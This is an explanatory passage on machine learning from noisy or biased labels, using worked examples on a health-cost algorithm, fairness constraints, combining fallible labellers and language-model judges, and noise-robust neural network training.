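Taking each reading twice allows the true slope of 2 to be recovered. If the two errors are independent, the covariance of the two readings is σx², or 100, and dividing it by the variance of a single reading, 125, gives a reliability of 0.8. The corrected slope is then 1.6/0.8 = 2. Averaging the readings helps less, raising the slope to 1.78 with two readings and 1.88 with four. If the readings share part of their error, perhaps because the probe stays in the same unusually wet spot, the estimated reliability will be too high. With 15 of the 25 units of error variance in common, the estimate would be 0.92 and the corrected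 slope only 1.74.

Another remedy is an instrumental variable, which is related to true moisture but not to the meter's error, and affects growth only through moisture. The grower could choose half the plants at random and water them more. If these plants average 10 points more on the meter and grow 20 mm more than the rest, the slope is 20/10 = 2 mm per point, because the meter's random errors average out within each group. More generally, the slope is the covariance of the instrument with growth divided by its covariance with the readings. The estimate will be wrong if the extra water also carries fertiliser, and the grower could not detect this from the readings.

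### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Hospitals in the United States use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Becker's Hospital Review, citing The Wall Street Journal, identifies it as an Optum product. The algorithm used a year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's medical costs in the following year. Hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of need. At the hospital in the study, patients with predicted costs above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

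Obermeyer and colleagues analyzed the scores, costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. With the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, which the researchers attribute to barriers to care and to patients' relations with doctors. Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore have understated the needs of Black patients.

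To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors corrected little of the disparity. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, and the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

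Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new predictors on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each predictor ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
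| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the Black share of this group, while the other columns changed much less. The number of recorded conditions is also a proxy, since patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. But the study also found that Black patients had worse laboratory results at the same score, including more severe diabetes and anaemia.

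*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre. However, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and confirmed the disparity. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Replacing the cost label with an index of both health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The correction required a measure of health that did not depend on spending, but no change to the learning method.

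### When a fairness constraint recovers the right rule

Sometimes nobody has a better label. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) asked whether a learner could instead use the knowledge that two groups are alike in some respect. In their model, group A's data are accurate but group B's are biased. A suitable applicant from group B stays in the data with probability k₊ and an unsuitable one with probability k₋. The label of each remaining suitable applicant from group B then changes to unsuitable with probability ν.

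The learner looks for the rule with the fewest errors on these data, subject to a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires the rule to accept the same share of applicants labelled suitable in each group. The best rule satisfies this constraint even on the biased data, because the bias removes or relabels suitable applicants from group B without regard to their other features, so those who keep the label are a representative sample of all suitable applicants in the group.

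Suppose a quarter of applicants belong to group B, nobody is missing from the data, and half of the suitable applicants from group B are wrongly labelled unsuitable. Of every 1,000 applicants whom the best rule accepts, 750 belong to group A and 250 to group B, and 80% of each group are suitable. Group B therefore has 200 suitable applicants, but only 100 are labelled suitable, and the other 150 applicants are labelled unsuitable. An unconstrained learner rejects all 250 because this produces 100 apparent errors, whereas accepting them produces 150. Under equal opportunity, the learner would have to reject group A's applicants too, which would add 450 errors, so it keeps the best rule.

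Let r be group B's share of the population and q the share of people about whom even the best rule is wrong. Blum and Stangl prove that the constrained learner finds the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2q) + r[(1 − q)k₊(1 − 2ν) − qk₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2q) + r[(1 − q)k₋ − qk₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

In the example, the first expression is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4, matching the 450 and 50 errors per 1,000 applicants. Rejecting everyone would look best if this expression were negative, and accepting everyone would look best if the second were. When group B makes up at most a quarter of the population, both conditions hold for any q below one third, no matter how severe the bias is. But if group B made up half the population and q were 0.4, the same mislabelling would lead the learner to reject everyone.

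Other corrections worked in fewer cases. Reweighting group B so that it has the same share of positive labels as group A corrects either missing applicants or wrong labels, but can fail when both occur. Suppose group B has 300 suitable and 900 unsuitable applicants, two thirds of the unsuitable ones are missing from the data, and half of the suitable ones have the wrong label. This leaves 150 positive labels out of 600, still a quarter, so there seems to be nothing to correct even though half of the suitable applicants are labelled unsuitable. Requiring equal acceptance rates in the two groups also fails, because the best rule violates this requirement on data with missing applicants.

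The theorem also assumes that the best rule accepts the same share of both groups and is wrong equally often in each, so that suitable applicants are equally common in both. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) relax part of this assumption by letting the best rule's error rate vary from person to person below a limit. They also extend the result to other distributions and types of rule, and show that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient in Blum and Stangl's setting. But the best rule still has to be fair in the required sense, and there is no way to confirm from the biased data that it is. For example, if half the applicants in some part of group B have positive labels, all the applicants there may be suitable, with half of them mislabelled, or half may be unsuitable.

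In the study of the health algorithm, Black patients had 1.9 active illnesses on average and White patients 1.2, so a correction that assumed equal need would have been wrong. A recruiter who undervalues applicants from group B only when they lack a degree would violate another assumption, that the bias does not depend on the applicants' features.

### Test sets with the same fault

As with the pathologist's labels, the worse of two rules can score higher on a test set from the same source as the training data. Brodley and Friedl warn in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* that high accuracy on such a test set may only mean that a learner has fitted the systematic errors well. The two rules in the hiring example compare as follows.

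| Rule for the 1,000 applicants | Errors according to the biased labels | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 300 | 200 |
| Accept group A, reject group B | 250 | 350 |

The health algorithm passed a similar test, since its scores matched later costs for both groups. Likewise, a test set from the greenhouse contains no field plants, and a test set measured with the old meter does not show what will happen with the new meter.

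Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose AEquity, a measure for detecting bias in health datasets. It uses learning curves, which show how a learner's performance changes as it receives more examples. Such a curve can suggest that a group needs more data, but a consistently wrong label may be as easy to learn as a correct one. Comparing error rates between groups also has limits. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* warns that standard fairness measures need care in medicine, because patient populations and the consequences of errors differ.

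A small independent check can be more informative than a large test set with the same fault. The employer could give 50 of the 250 applicants from group B a work trial, with assessors who do not know which group they belong to. The old labels mark 40% of group B as suitable. If the true share is 80%, the trials will typically give an estimate within about six percentage points of it. The employer has to pick the 50 at random, because a trial of only the applicants the recruiter approved would again leave out those the recruiter wrongly rejected.

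## Combining several fallible labellers

When a work trial or a laboratory test is not possible, an employer or a grower can have several people label the same examples and compare their answers. If two of them disagree, it seems that at least one must be wrong. Working out who is wrong is circular, because it requires the right answers, and those depend on knowing whom to trust.

### Votes and weights

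The simplest way to combine labels is to accept the one that most labellers give. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed this method in 1785 in what is now called the jury theorem. If labellers make independent errors and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of labellers grows. With labellers who are right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Errors are independent if, among plants with the same true condition, one labeller's mistake makes another's no more likely.

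A plain majority works badly when labellers differ in skill. Suppose one labeller has an accuracy of 0.9 and two others have 0.6. The majority is right 79% of the time, so the grower would do better to ask only the first. If both conditions are equally common, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a condition by p/(1 − p) for each vote in its favour, where p is the voter's accuracy. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets the weight

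w = log(p/(1 − p)).

A labeller with an accuracy of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20, and one with an accuracy of 0.6 gets 0.41. Two labellers with an accuracy of 0.6 together weigh 0.81, so if both disagree with the better labeller, the odds are still 4 to 1 that the better labeller is right. It would take six of them to outweigh the better labeller. A labeller who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts that Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that this weighting is the best possible rule if errors are independent and the accuracies are known.

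### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The accuracies are usually unknown, but agreement between labellers contains information about them. Two independent labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

m₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

With three labellers, three such equations give (2p₁ − 1)² = m₁₂m₁₃/m₂₃. Suppose the first labeller agrees with the second on 74% of plants and with the third on 66%, while the second and third agree on 62%. Then m₁₂ = 0.48, m₁₃ = 0.32 and m₂₃ = 0.24, so (2p₁ − 1)² is 0.64 and p₁ is 0.9. The other two accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7. Taking the positive root assumes that the labellers are right more often than wrong.

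*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gave a method that works for any number of classes and allows for labellers who confuse some classes more than others. Its data were five anaesthetists' ratings of the health of 45 patients before surgery, according to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023).

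The method gives each labeller a table of error rates. The entry θⱼ(k, y) is the share of examples of true class k to which labeller j gives the label y. The calculation starts with a guess at the true labels, often the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps. The first treats the guess as the truth, counts how common each class is and fills in every labeller's table. The second uses the tables to calculate a new probability for each class k of each example,

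P(k | labels) ∝ πₖ · θ₁(k, y₁) · θ₂(k, y₂) · …,

where πₖ is the share of class k. These probabilities become the next guess, so an example that is 70% likely to be diseased counts as 0.7 of a diseased plant. The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose pathologists A, B and C each label 100 plants. The last two columns give the probability that a plant is diseased.

| Who says "diseased" | Plants | Majority | After one round | At the end |
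|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 31 | diseased | 99.7% | 99% |
| A and B | 4 | diseased | 90% | 83% |
| A and C | 4 | diseased | 90% | 83% |
| B and C | 7 | diseased | 69% | 29% |
| Only A | 2 | healthy | 20% | 18% |
| Only B | 12 | healthy | 6% | 2% |
| Only C | 12 | healthy | 6% | 2% |
| Nobody | 28 | healthy | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The majority calls 46 plants diseased and 54 healthy. Measured against this guess, A says "diseased" for 39 of the 46 and 2 of the 54. B and C each say it for 42 of the 46, but also for 12 of the 54. For the seven plants that only B and C call diseased, the two products are

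diseased: 0.46 × 7/46 × (42/46)² = 0.058
healthy: 0.54 × 52/54 × (12/54)² = 0.026.

The probability of disease is therefore 0.058/(0.058 + 0.026), or 69%. It drops below one half in the fifth round and settles at 29%. In the tables by then, B and C each call about 30% of healthy plants diseased, so they will sometimes both do so by chance. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) speeds up the calculation by turning each probability into a definite label in every round. Here it would stop at the majority's answers, because no probability crosses one half in the first round.

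The data in this example can't be used to test whether the pathologists' errors were independent. The eight counts add up to 100, so only seven can vary freely, and the model has seven unknowns (the share of diseased plants and two error rates for each pathologist). It therefore fits the counts exactly. Pullin and colleagues point out that with small samples, the original method often estimates an error rate as exactly 0 or 1, which is rarely plausible. Their software avoids this by adding the equivalent of about eight imagined ratings for each class, 60% of them correct.

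Researchers still use the method. *BayesPath* (2026) applies it to an AI system that examines each tissue slide several times, and finds the system's main errors, such as labelling heart tissue as muscle, without using the true labels.

### Paid crowds

Online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where anyone can do small tasks for pay, made labelling by many people cheap. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues used Mechanical Turk to collect ten labels per item for five language tasks whose items experts had already labelled. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total. In three of the tasks, workers chose between fixed answers.

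| Question | Labels | Cost | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 8,000 | $8.00 | 89.7% |
| Which of two events came first? | 4,620 | $13.86 | 94% |
| Which meaning does "president" have here? | 1,770 | $1.76 | 99.4% |

Snow and colleagues then weighted each worker's labels using an error table estimated from examples with expert labels, and tested the result on other examples. Across panels of two to ten workers, weighting raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the first task and 3.4 on the second. In another task, rating the emotions in headlines, it took an average of four workers to match one expert, although even ten were not enough for the emotion of fear.

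Snow and colleagues also trained simple programs to predict these ratings. For five of the seven scales, a program trained on one rating per headline, drawn from several workers, did better than one trained on a single expert's ratings. They suggest that an expert's personal bias affects every headline, whereas ratings from several workers mix their biases.

Error tables help separate useless workers from biased ones. If 90% of plants are healthy, a worker who calls every plant healthy is right 90% of the time, but the labels provide no information because diseased plants get the same answer. A worker who always swaps two classes is always wrong about them, but the grower can recover the correct labels by swapping them back. Ipeirotis (2011) therefore recommends reversing known biases before scoring a worker.

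Ten labels per example cost ten times as much as one, so Dekel and Shamir, in *Vox Populi*, looked for bad labellers when each example has only one label. They train a rule on all the data, treat its answers as the truth and remove every labeller who disagrees with it too often. Even a mediocre rule can rank the labellers correctly, by the same reasoning as in Angluin and Laird's model. If the rule is right more than half the time and its errors are independent of the labellers' errors, less accurate labellers disagree with it more often. In their experiment, 375 workers judged whether web pages matched search queries. Each of over 8,000 query-page pairs had 15 labels, and the majority label served as the truth. The program saw only one label per pair, chosen at random. Removing the worst labellers until half the data remained reduced the noise rate from 0.35 to 0.27. The gain was smaller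 when each labeller contributed only about four labels.

If most of the labellers wrongly think that yellow leaves mean disease, however, the rule will repeat their mistake, and the method will remove the few who know better. In *Good Learners for Evil Teachers* (2009), Dekel and Shamir instead limit how much any one labeller can influence the rule. Their analysis allows bad labellers to collude, but assumes that the bad ones supply a minority of the data and don't know which examples the good labellers have.

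### Labelling programs

The labellers can also be short programs. In data programming, an expert writes labelling functions such as "spots mean diseased" or "yellow leaves in dry soil mean healthy". Each function labels only the plants it applies to, and functions may contradict one another. *Data Programming* (2016) models them as noisy labellers, fits the model to their output, and uses it to clean up the labels for training. The learner can then pick up on features that none of the functions use. When the task was extracting facts from text, the method raised a neural network's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false facts, by almost six points.

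The best-known system of this kind is Snorkel. In a user study reported in *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), subject experts built models 2.8 times faster, and with 45.5% better predictive performance on average, than with seven hours of hand labelling. Changing a function also relabels the whole collection at once, which a crowd cannot do. But functions written by the same expert may share a mistake, and two that test yellowness in slightly different ways are close to being one function counted twice. Snorkel's design therefore allows for correlated functions.

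### Labellers who are wrong together

The formula for estimating accuracy from agreement can be badly wrong when labellers share errors. Suppose one pathologist is right about 90% of plants and a second about 70%, while a third copies the second. The first agrees with each of the others on 66% of plants, and the second and third always agree. The values of m are then 0.32, 0.32 and 1, and the estimated accuracies are 66% for the first pathologist and 100% for the other two. The formula in effect treats the copied labels as the truth. Labelling more plants would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

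For panels with correlated errors, survey statisticians have a rough measure of how much evidence the votes contain. If the errors of n voters have an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent errors. The panel is therefore worth

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 no panel is worth more than two votes.

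Language models now often act as labellers, but their errors can be correlated, which makes agreement among them weaker evidence than developers may assume. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,000 items. For each item, the models decided whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation where the models made each kind of error at the same rate but independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

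Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%, slightly worse than plain voting. Choosing models from different developers did not help much, since the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Hard items could explain some of the shared errors, but allowing for difficulty accounted for only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 13.5% with a finer scale of difficulty. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may miss what makes an item hard for a model.

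Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors can overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different developers, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had an error correlation of 0.56. The table shows results for 400 pairs of answers.

| Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
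|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The same three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| These six and five smaller open models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective votes was the most accurate. This can happen because the measure ignores how accurate each voter is. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts for labelling online shopping data. It was worth only about 2.6 votes but was more accurate than any of its members. A panel with few effective votes can therefore still be worth using, but there is reason to distrust its unanimous labels. In Kohli's test, the models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9% of them.

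A small independent check can expose the shared error, as with the employer's work trials. If a laboratory tests 50 random plants, the better pathologist will be right on roughly 45 and the other two on about 35 each. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to find shared mistakes and choose a voting rule. When they did this with 100 human-labelled examples for each of eight collections of factual claims, plain majority voting performed best on all eight.

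### Disagreement that is not error

Kohli treats the majority answer of 100 people as correct, but acknowledges that on divided items it may only reflect the more common preference. The finding about shared errors does not depend on those items, since the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. But an accuracy of 72% means less if some items have no single correct answer.

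Treating disagreement as noise around one truth makes the most sense when the question has a factual answer. A plant is either infected or not, even if pathologists disagree. In the task about the word "president", the crowd's majority differed from the expert label on only one of 177 examples. There, the expert had classified the president of Egypt as the head of a company, and nine of ten workers rejected that answer. Keeping both answers as legitimate readings would have preserved a slip. Averaging also works well on slips, and a grower deciding whether to spray needs one answer in any case.

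The opposing view starts from questions on which people still disagree however many labels are collected. Kohli cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) and Plank (2022) for the view that human disagreement about what follows from a text is systematic. Take the text "A man stands on a stage with a guitar" and the statement "A musician is about to perform." Some readers accept the statement because it is probably true, and others reject it because it could be false. Neither group has made a mistake, but if the first is larger, Dawid and Skene's method will treat the stricter readers as inaccurate and give their votes less weight on other items too. Pullin and colleagues aim to estimate the true class only so far as it is "meaningful and well-defined".

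A single round of labels often can't show which of these views is right. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on a question. Two people chosen at random then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), whether the minority made slips or hold a different view. Asking the same people again a few weeks later separates the two cases. If the minority answers are independent slips that anyone might make, each person will repeat their first answer only 58% of the time. If people hold settled views, nearly all will repeat it. In Dawid and Skene's data, one anaesthetist rated the same patients three times, several weeks apart.

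A consistent answer can still be wrong, as with the pathologist who has the mistaken belief about yellow leaves. A laboratory test or a later outcome, where one exists, can show who is wrong. Otherwise the grower or researcher can make the question more precise. If readers split over the guitarist but nearly all agree once they are asked whether the statement must be true, the original wording was ambiguous. Some disagreements will remain even among people who understand the question in the same way and know the same facts, for instance over whether a joke is offensive. A learner can then predict the share of people who would give each answer, much as a leaf in Quinlan's trees could store a proportion instead of a class. This requires a dataset that keeps the individual labels, because one that stores only the majority label records a vote of 51 to 49 in the same way as a vote of 100 to 0.

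## Random label errors in neural networks

Many datasets for training neural networks have only one label per example, often from a paid worker or from the text around an image on a web page. If that label is wrong, there is no second label to compare it with, and the damage depends on how closely the network fits the wrong label.

A neural network uses many adjustable weights, often more than there are training examples, to turn features into a probability for each class. The loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the label. It is usually −ln p, where p is the probability of the labelled class, so it is 0.1 if p is 0.9 and 2.3 if p is 0.1. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss. One pass through the training set is called an epoch.

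### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether the design of large networks, or the regularisation used in training, kept them from fitting noise. Many researchers had assumed so because these networks did well on new images. Regularisation means any measure that limits how closely a learner fits its training data, as pruning does for decision trees. The team used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They replaced every label with a random one, so that the labels had no relation to the images, and trained networks without regularisation.

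| Network | Labels | Accuracy on training set | Accuracy on test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | true | 100% | 85.8% |
| Inception | random | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | true | 100% | 76.1% |
| AlexNet | random | 99.8% | 9.9% |

The networks reproduced the random labels almost perfectly with the same settings and only somewhat longer training. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels, and about 90% even with regularisation.

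Angluin and Laird's learner chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, but this gives no protection against label errors here, because some setting of the weights fits all the labels, whatever they are. The sample-size guarantees are also useless for a class of rules that can fit any labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still describes it as a puzzle that such networks generalise well from true labels.

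Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks again fitted every label, but their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels instead of jumping to the level of guessing. The networks had evidently both learned the real pattern and memorised the exceptions.

### Common patterns first

Neural networks largely learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on separate validation images peaked while the networks still misclassified many training examples, then fell as they fitted the random labels.

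One explanation is that each training step averages the adjustments from a batch of examples. Similar images with the same label produce similar adjustments, which add up, while random labels produce conflicting ones, which mostly cancel. Once the network has fitted the common pattern, the correctly labelled images have little loss left, so the wrong labels cause most of the further adjustment.

With enough data, a neural network can learn the common pattern even when random labels far outnumber correct ones. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept all the correct labels and added randomly labelled copies of the images. A network trained with 100 random labels for every correct one still classified 91% of MNIST test digits correctly, and another trained with ten for every correct one reached 85% on CIFAR-10.

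Counting labels shows how this is possible. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit. With 100 random labels added per image, the sevens have 600,000 random labels, of which about 60,000 are "seven" by chance. The correct labels bring the total for "seven" to about 66,000, compared with about 60,000 for each other digit. A single image of a seven has only about 11 labels of "seven" and 10 of each other digit, so chance often puts a wrong digit ahead. Over all the sevens, chance changes the lead of 6,000 by only a few hundred.

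These results seem to conflict with those in *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020), which trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 after replacing some of the labels with random ones.

| Labels replaced | Test accuracy, best epoch | Test accuracy, last ten epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.8% | 82.7% |
| 50% | 79.4% | 57.9% |
| 80% | 62.9% | 26.1% |
| 90% | 42.7% | 16.8% |

In the last row, 19% of the labels are correct, including those that are right by chance. Rolnick and colleagues added ten random labels for every correct one, which makes almost the same share correct, 18%, yet their network reached 85% accuracy. The two experiments used different networks and different amounts of data. Replacing labels left about 5,000 that were certain to be correct, while adding labels kept all 50,000. Rolnick and colleagues found that the number of correct labels a network needs grows slightly faster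 than the ratio of random to correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, their network needed about 2,000 correct labels at a ratio of ten and 10,000 at a ratio of fifty.

The kind of noise also matters. When Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong labels more common than others, accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a matching limit for certain networks. If wrong labels are spread evenly over K classes and data is unlimited, these networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the noise rate is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. No remedy is necessary under those conditions, so remedies are meant for cases where data is limited, training is long or noise is uneven.

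### Stopping early and slowing memorisation

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the network memorises the errors. The developer measures accuracy on validation examples after each epoch and keeps the weights from the epoch with the highest accuracy. In Li and colleagues' experiments with half the labels random, using the best epoch gave 79.4% accuracy instead of 57.9%. This gain is an upper limit, because they chose the best epoch using the test labels. The validation labels may contain random errors too. If these errors are uniform across classes, they shrink every difference in measured accuracy by the same factor (1 − 2η for two classes, where η is the probability that a label is flipped), so apart from chance the peak stays at the same epoch.

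Regularisation slows memorisation. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, which makes it harder to store one odd example in a few of them. Arpit and colleagues compared several regularisers and found that dropout was best at hindering the memorisation of random labels without reducing accuracy on real ones. Mixup trains the network on blends of two examples, such as 70% of one image and 30% of another, with the labels blended in the same proportions. In Li and colleagues' comparison, mixup raised final accuracy from 57.9% to 77.6% when half the labels were random. But accuracy had peaked at 87.1% earlier in training, so the network still lost almost ten points to memorisation.

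### Correcting the loss

Another approach changes the loss so that wrong labels cancel out on average. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived such a loss for class-conditional noise with two classes. Let y be +1 for diseased and −1 for healthy, and let ℓ(y) be the loss of a given prediction when the label is y. A diseased plant gets the wrong label with probability ρ₊ and a healthy one with probability ρ₋. The corrected loss ℓ* should have the right average for both kinds of plant:

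(1 − ρ₊) ℓ*(+1) + ρ₊ ℓ*(−1) = ℓ(+1)
ρ₋ ℓ*(+1) + (1 − ρ₋) ℓ*(−1) = ℓ(−1).

To remove ℓ*(−1), multiply the first equation by 1 − ρ₋ and the second by ρ₊, then subtract. This gives

ℓ*(+1) = [(1 − ρ₋) ℓ(+1) − ρ₊ ℓ(−1)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

and ℓ*(−1) follows by swapping the signs. If both rates are 20%, the formula for either label is

ℓ*(y) = (0.8 ℓ(y) − 0.2 ℓ(−y)) / 0.6.

Suppose the network gives a diseased plant a 90% probability of disease. With correct labels, its loss would be 0.105. The corrected loss is −0.627 if the label is "diseased" and 3.035 if it is "healthy". The plant is labelled "diseased" 80% of the time and "healthy" 20% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035, which is also 0.105. As with Kearns's corrected averages, the division magnifies chance variation, so the network needs more examples, especially as the sum of the two error rates approaches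 1.

Unequal error rates can also make the majority label wrong. Suppose 40% of diseased plants are labelled "healthy", but no healthy plants are mislabelled. If 35% of a group of similar plants are labelled "diseased", then 0.35/0.6, or 58%, of the group are actually diseased. Natarajan and colleagues show that the learner can correct for this by moving its threshold for predicting "diseased" from one half to (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the error rates for diseased and healthy plants. In this example, the new threshold is 30%.

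*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended loss correction to many classes. It puts the noise rates in a table T, where Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of class i has the label j. The "backward" correction applies the inverse of T to the losses, as above. The "forward" correction applies T to the network's predictions instead. If the network gives a plant a 90% probability of disease and both noise rates are 20%, the label should be "diseased" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and training compares this figure with the given label. Both corrections have the same best solution in theory, but the forward one did better in the experiments, perhaps because it avoids inverting T.

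A developer can estimate the noise rates by having experts check a sample of the labels, or by trying several rates and keeping the one that works best on held-out data, as Natarajan and colleagues did. Patrini and colleagues estimate the rates from the noisy labels alone. They first train an ordinary network, then look for an example of each class that clearly belongs to it. If the network gives the label "healthy" a probability of 0.2 for a clearly diseased plant, ρ₊ must be about 0.2. This works only if such examples exist and the network accurately estimates the probabilities of the noisy labels. A network that has memorised its training labels will be nearly certain of each one, so the estimated noise rates will be close to zero even if many labels are wrong.

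Correcting with a bad estimate can be worse than not correcting at all. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) compared several methods on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the mislabelled examples of a class all have the label of one particular other class, as when labellers confuse two similar breeds of dog.

| Method | 20% wrong, spread evenly | 50% wrong, spread evenly | 45% wrong, one other class |
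|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.3% | 48.9% | 49.5% |
| Forward correction | 84.6% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| Small-loss selection, one network | 80.8% | 71.1% | 58.1% |
| Co-teaching, two networks | 82.3% | 74.0% | 72.6% |

With 20% noise, forward correction was the best method. When 45% of the labels were changed to one other class, its accuracy fell below the 10% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the estimated table had made some wrong classes look like the right ones.

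### Training on the examples with small loss

The last two methods in the table rely on the order in which networks learn. Early in training, a wrong label usually has a large loss because it contradicts the pattern the network has already learned. The learner can therefore train only on the examples with the smallest losses.

A single network that selects its own training examples reinforces its mistakes. When it selects an example with a wrong label and trains on it, the example's loss falls, so the network selects it again. Co-teaching uses two networks with different starting weights. From each batch of 128 examples, each network picks those with the smallest losses for the other to train on. Both networks use every example at first, then drop a growing share over ten epochs until that share equals the noise rate. With 50% noise, each network ends up training on 64 examples per batch.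 Because the two networks make partly different mistakes, neither simply reinforces its own.

Han and colleagues assumed that the noise rate was known, and their results depended heavily on the share of examples they dropped. On MNIST with 45% of the labels switched to one other class, dropping 45% of the examples gave 88% accuracy, dropping 56% gave 98%, and dropping 68% gave 69%.

Li and colleagues' method, DivideMix, uses the losses to estimate the split between correct and incorrect labels, and also trains on the images whose labels it rejects. After ten epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10, it fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses, one for small losses and one for large, and uses them to calculate the probability w that each label is correct. Each of the two networks then trains on the other's division of the data. If w is at least one half, the new label is w times the given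 label plus 1 − w times the network's own prediction. Otherwise, the method replaces the label with the average prediction of both networks. Training then continues on blends of images, as in mixup.

DivideMix reached a final accuracy of 94.4% on CIFAR-10 with half the labels random, compared with 57.9% for ordinary training. On Clothing1M, a set of a million shopping photographs whose labels came from the surrounding text, accuracy rose only from 69.2% to 74.8%. Artificial noise that doesn't depend on the image is probably easier to separate out than the errors in data like Clothing1M.

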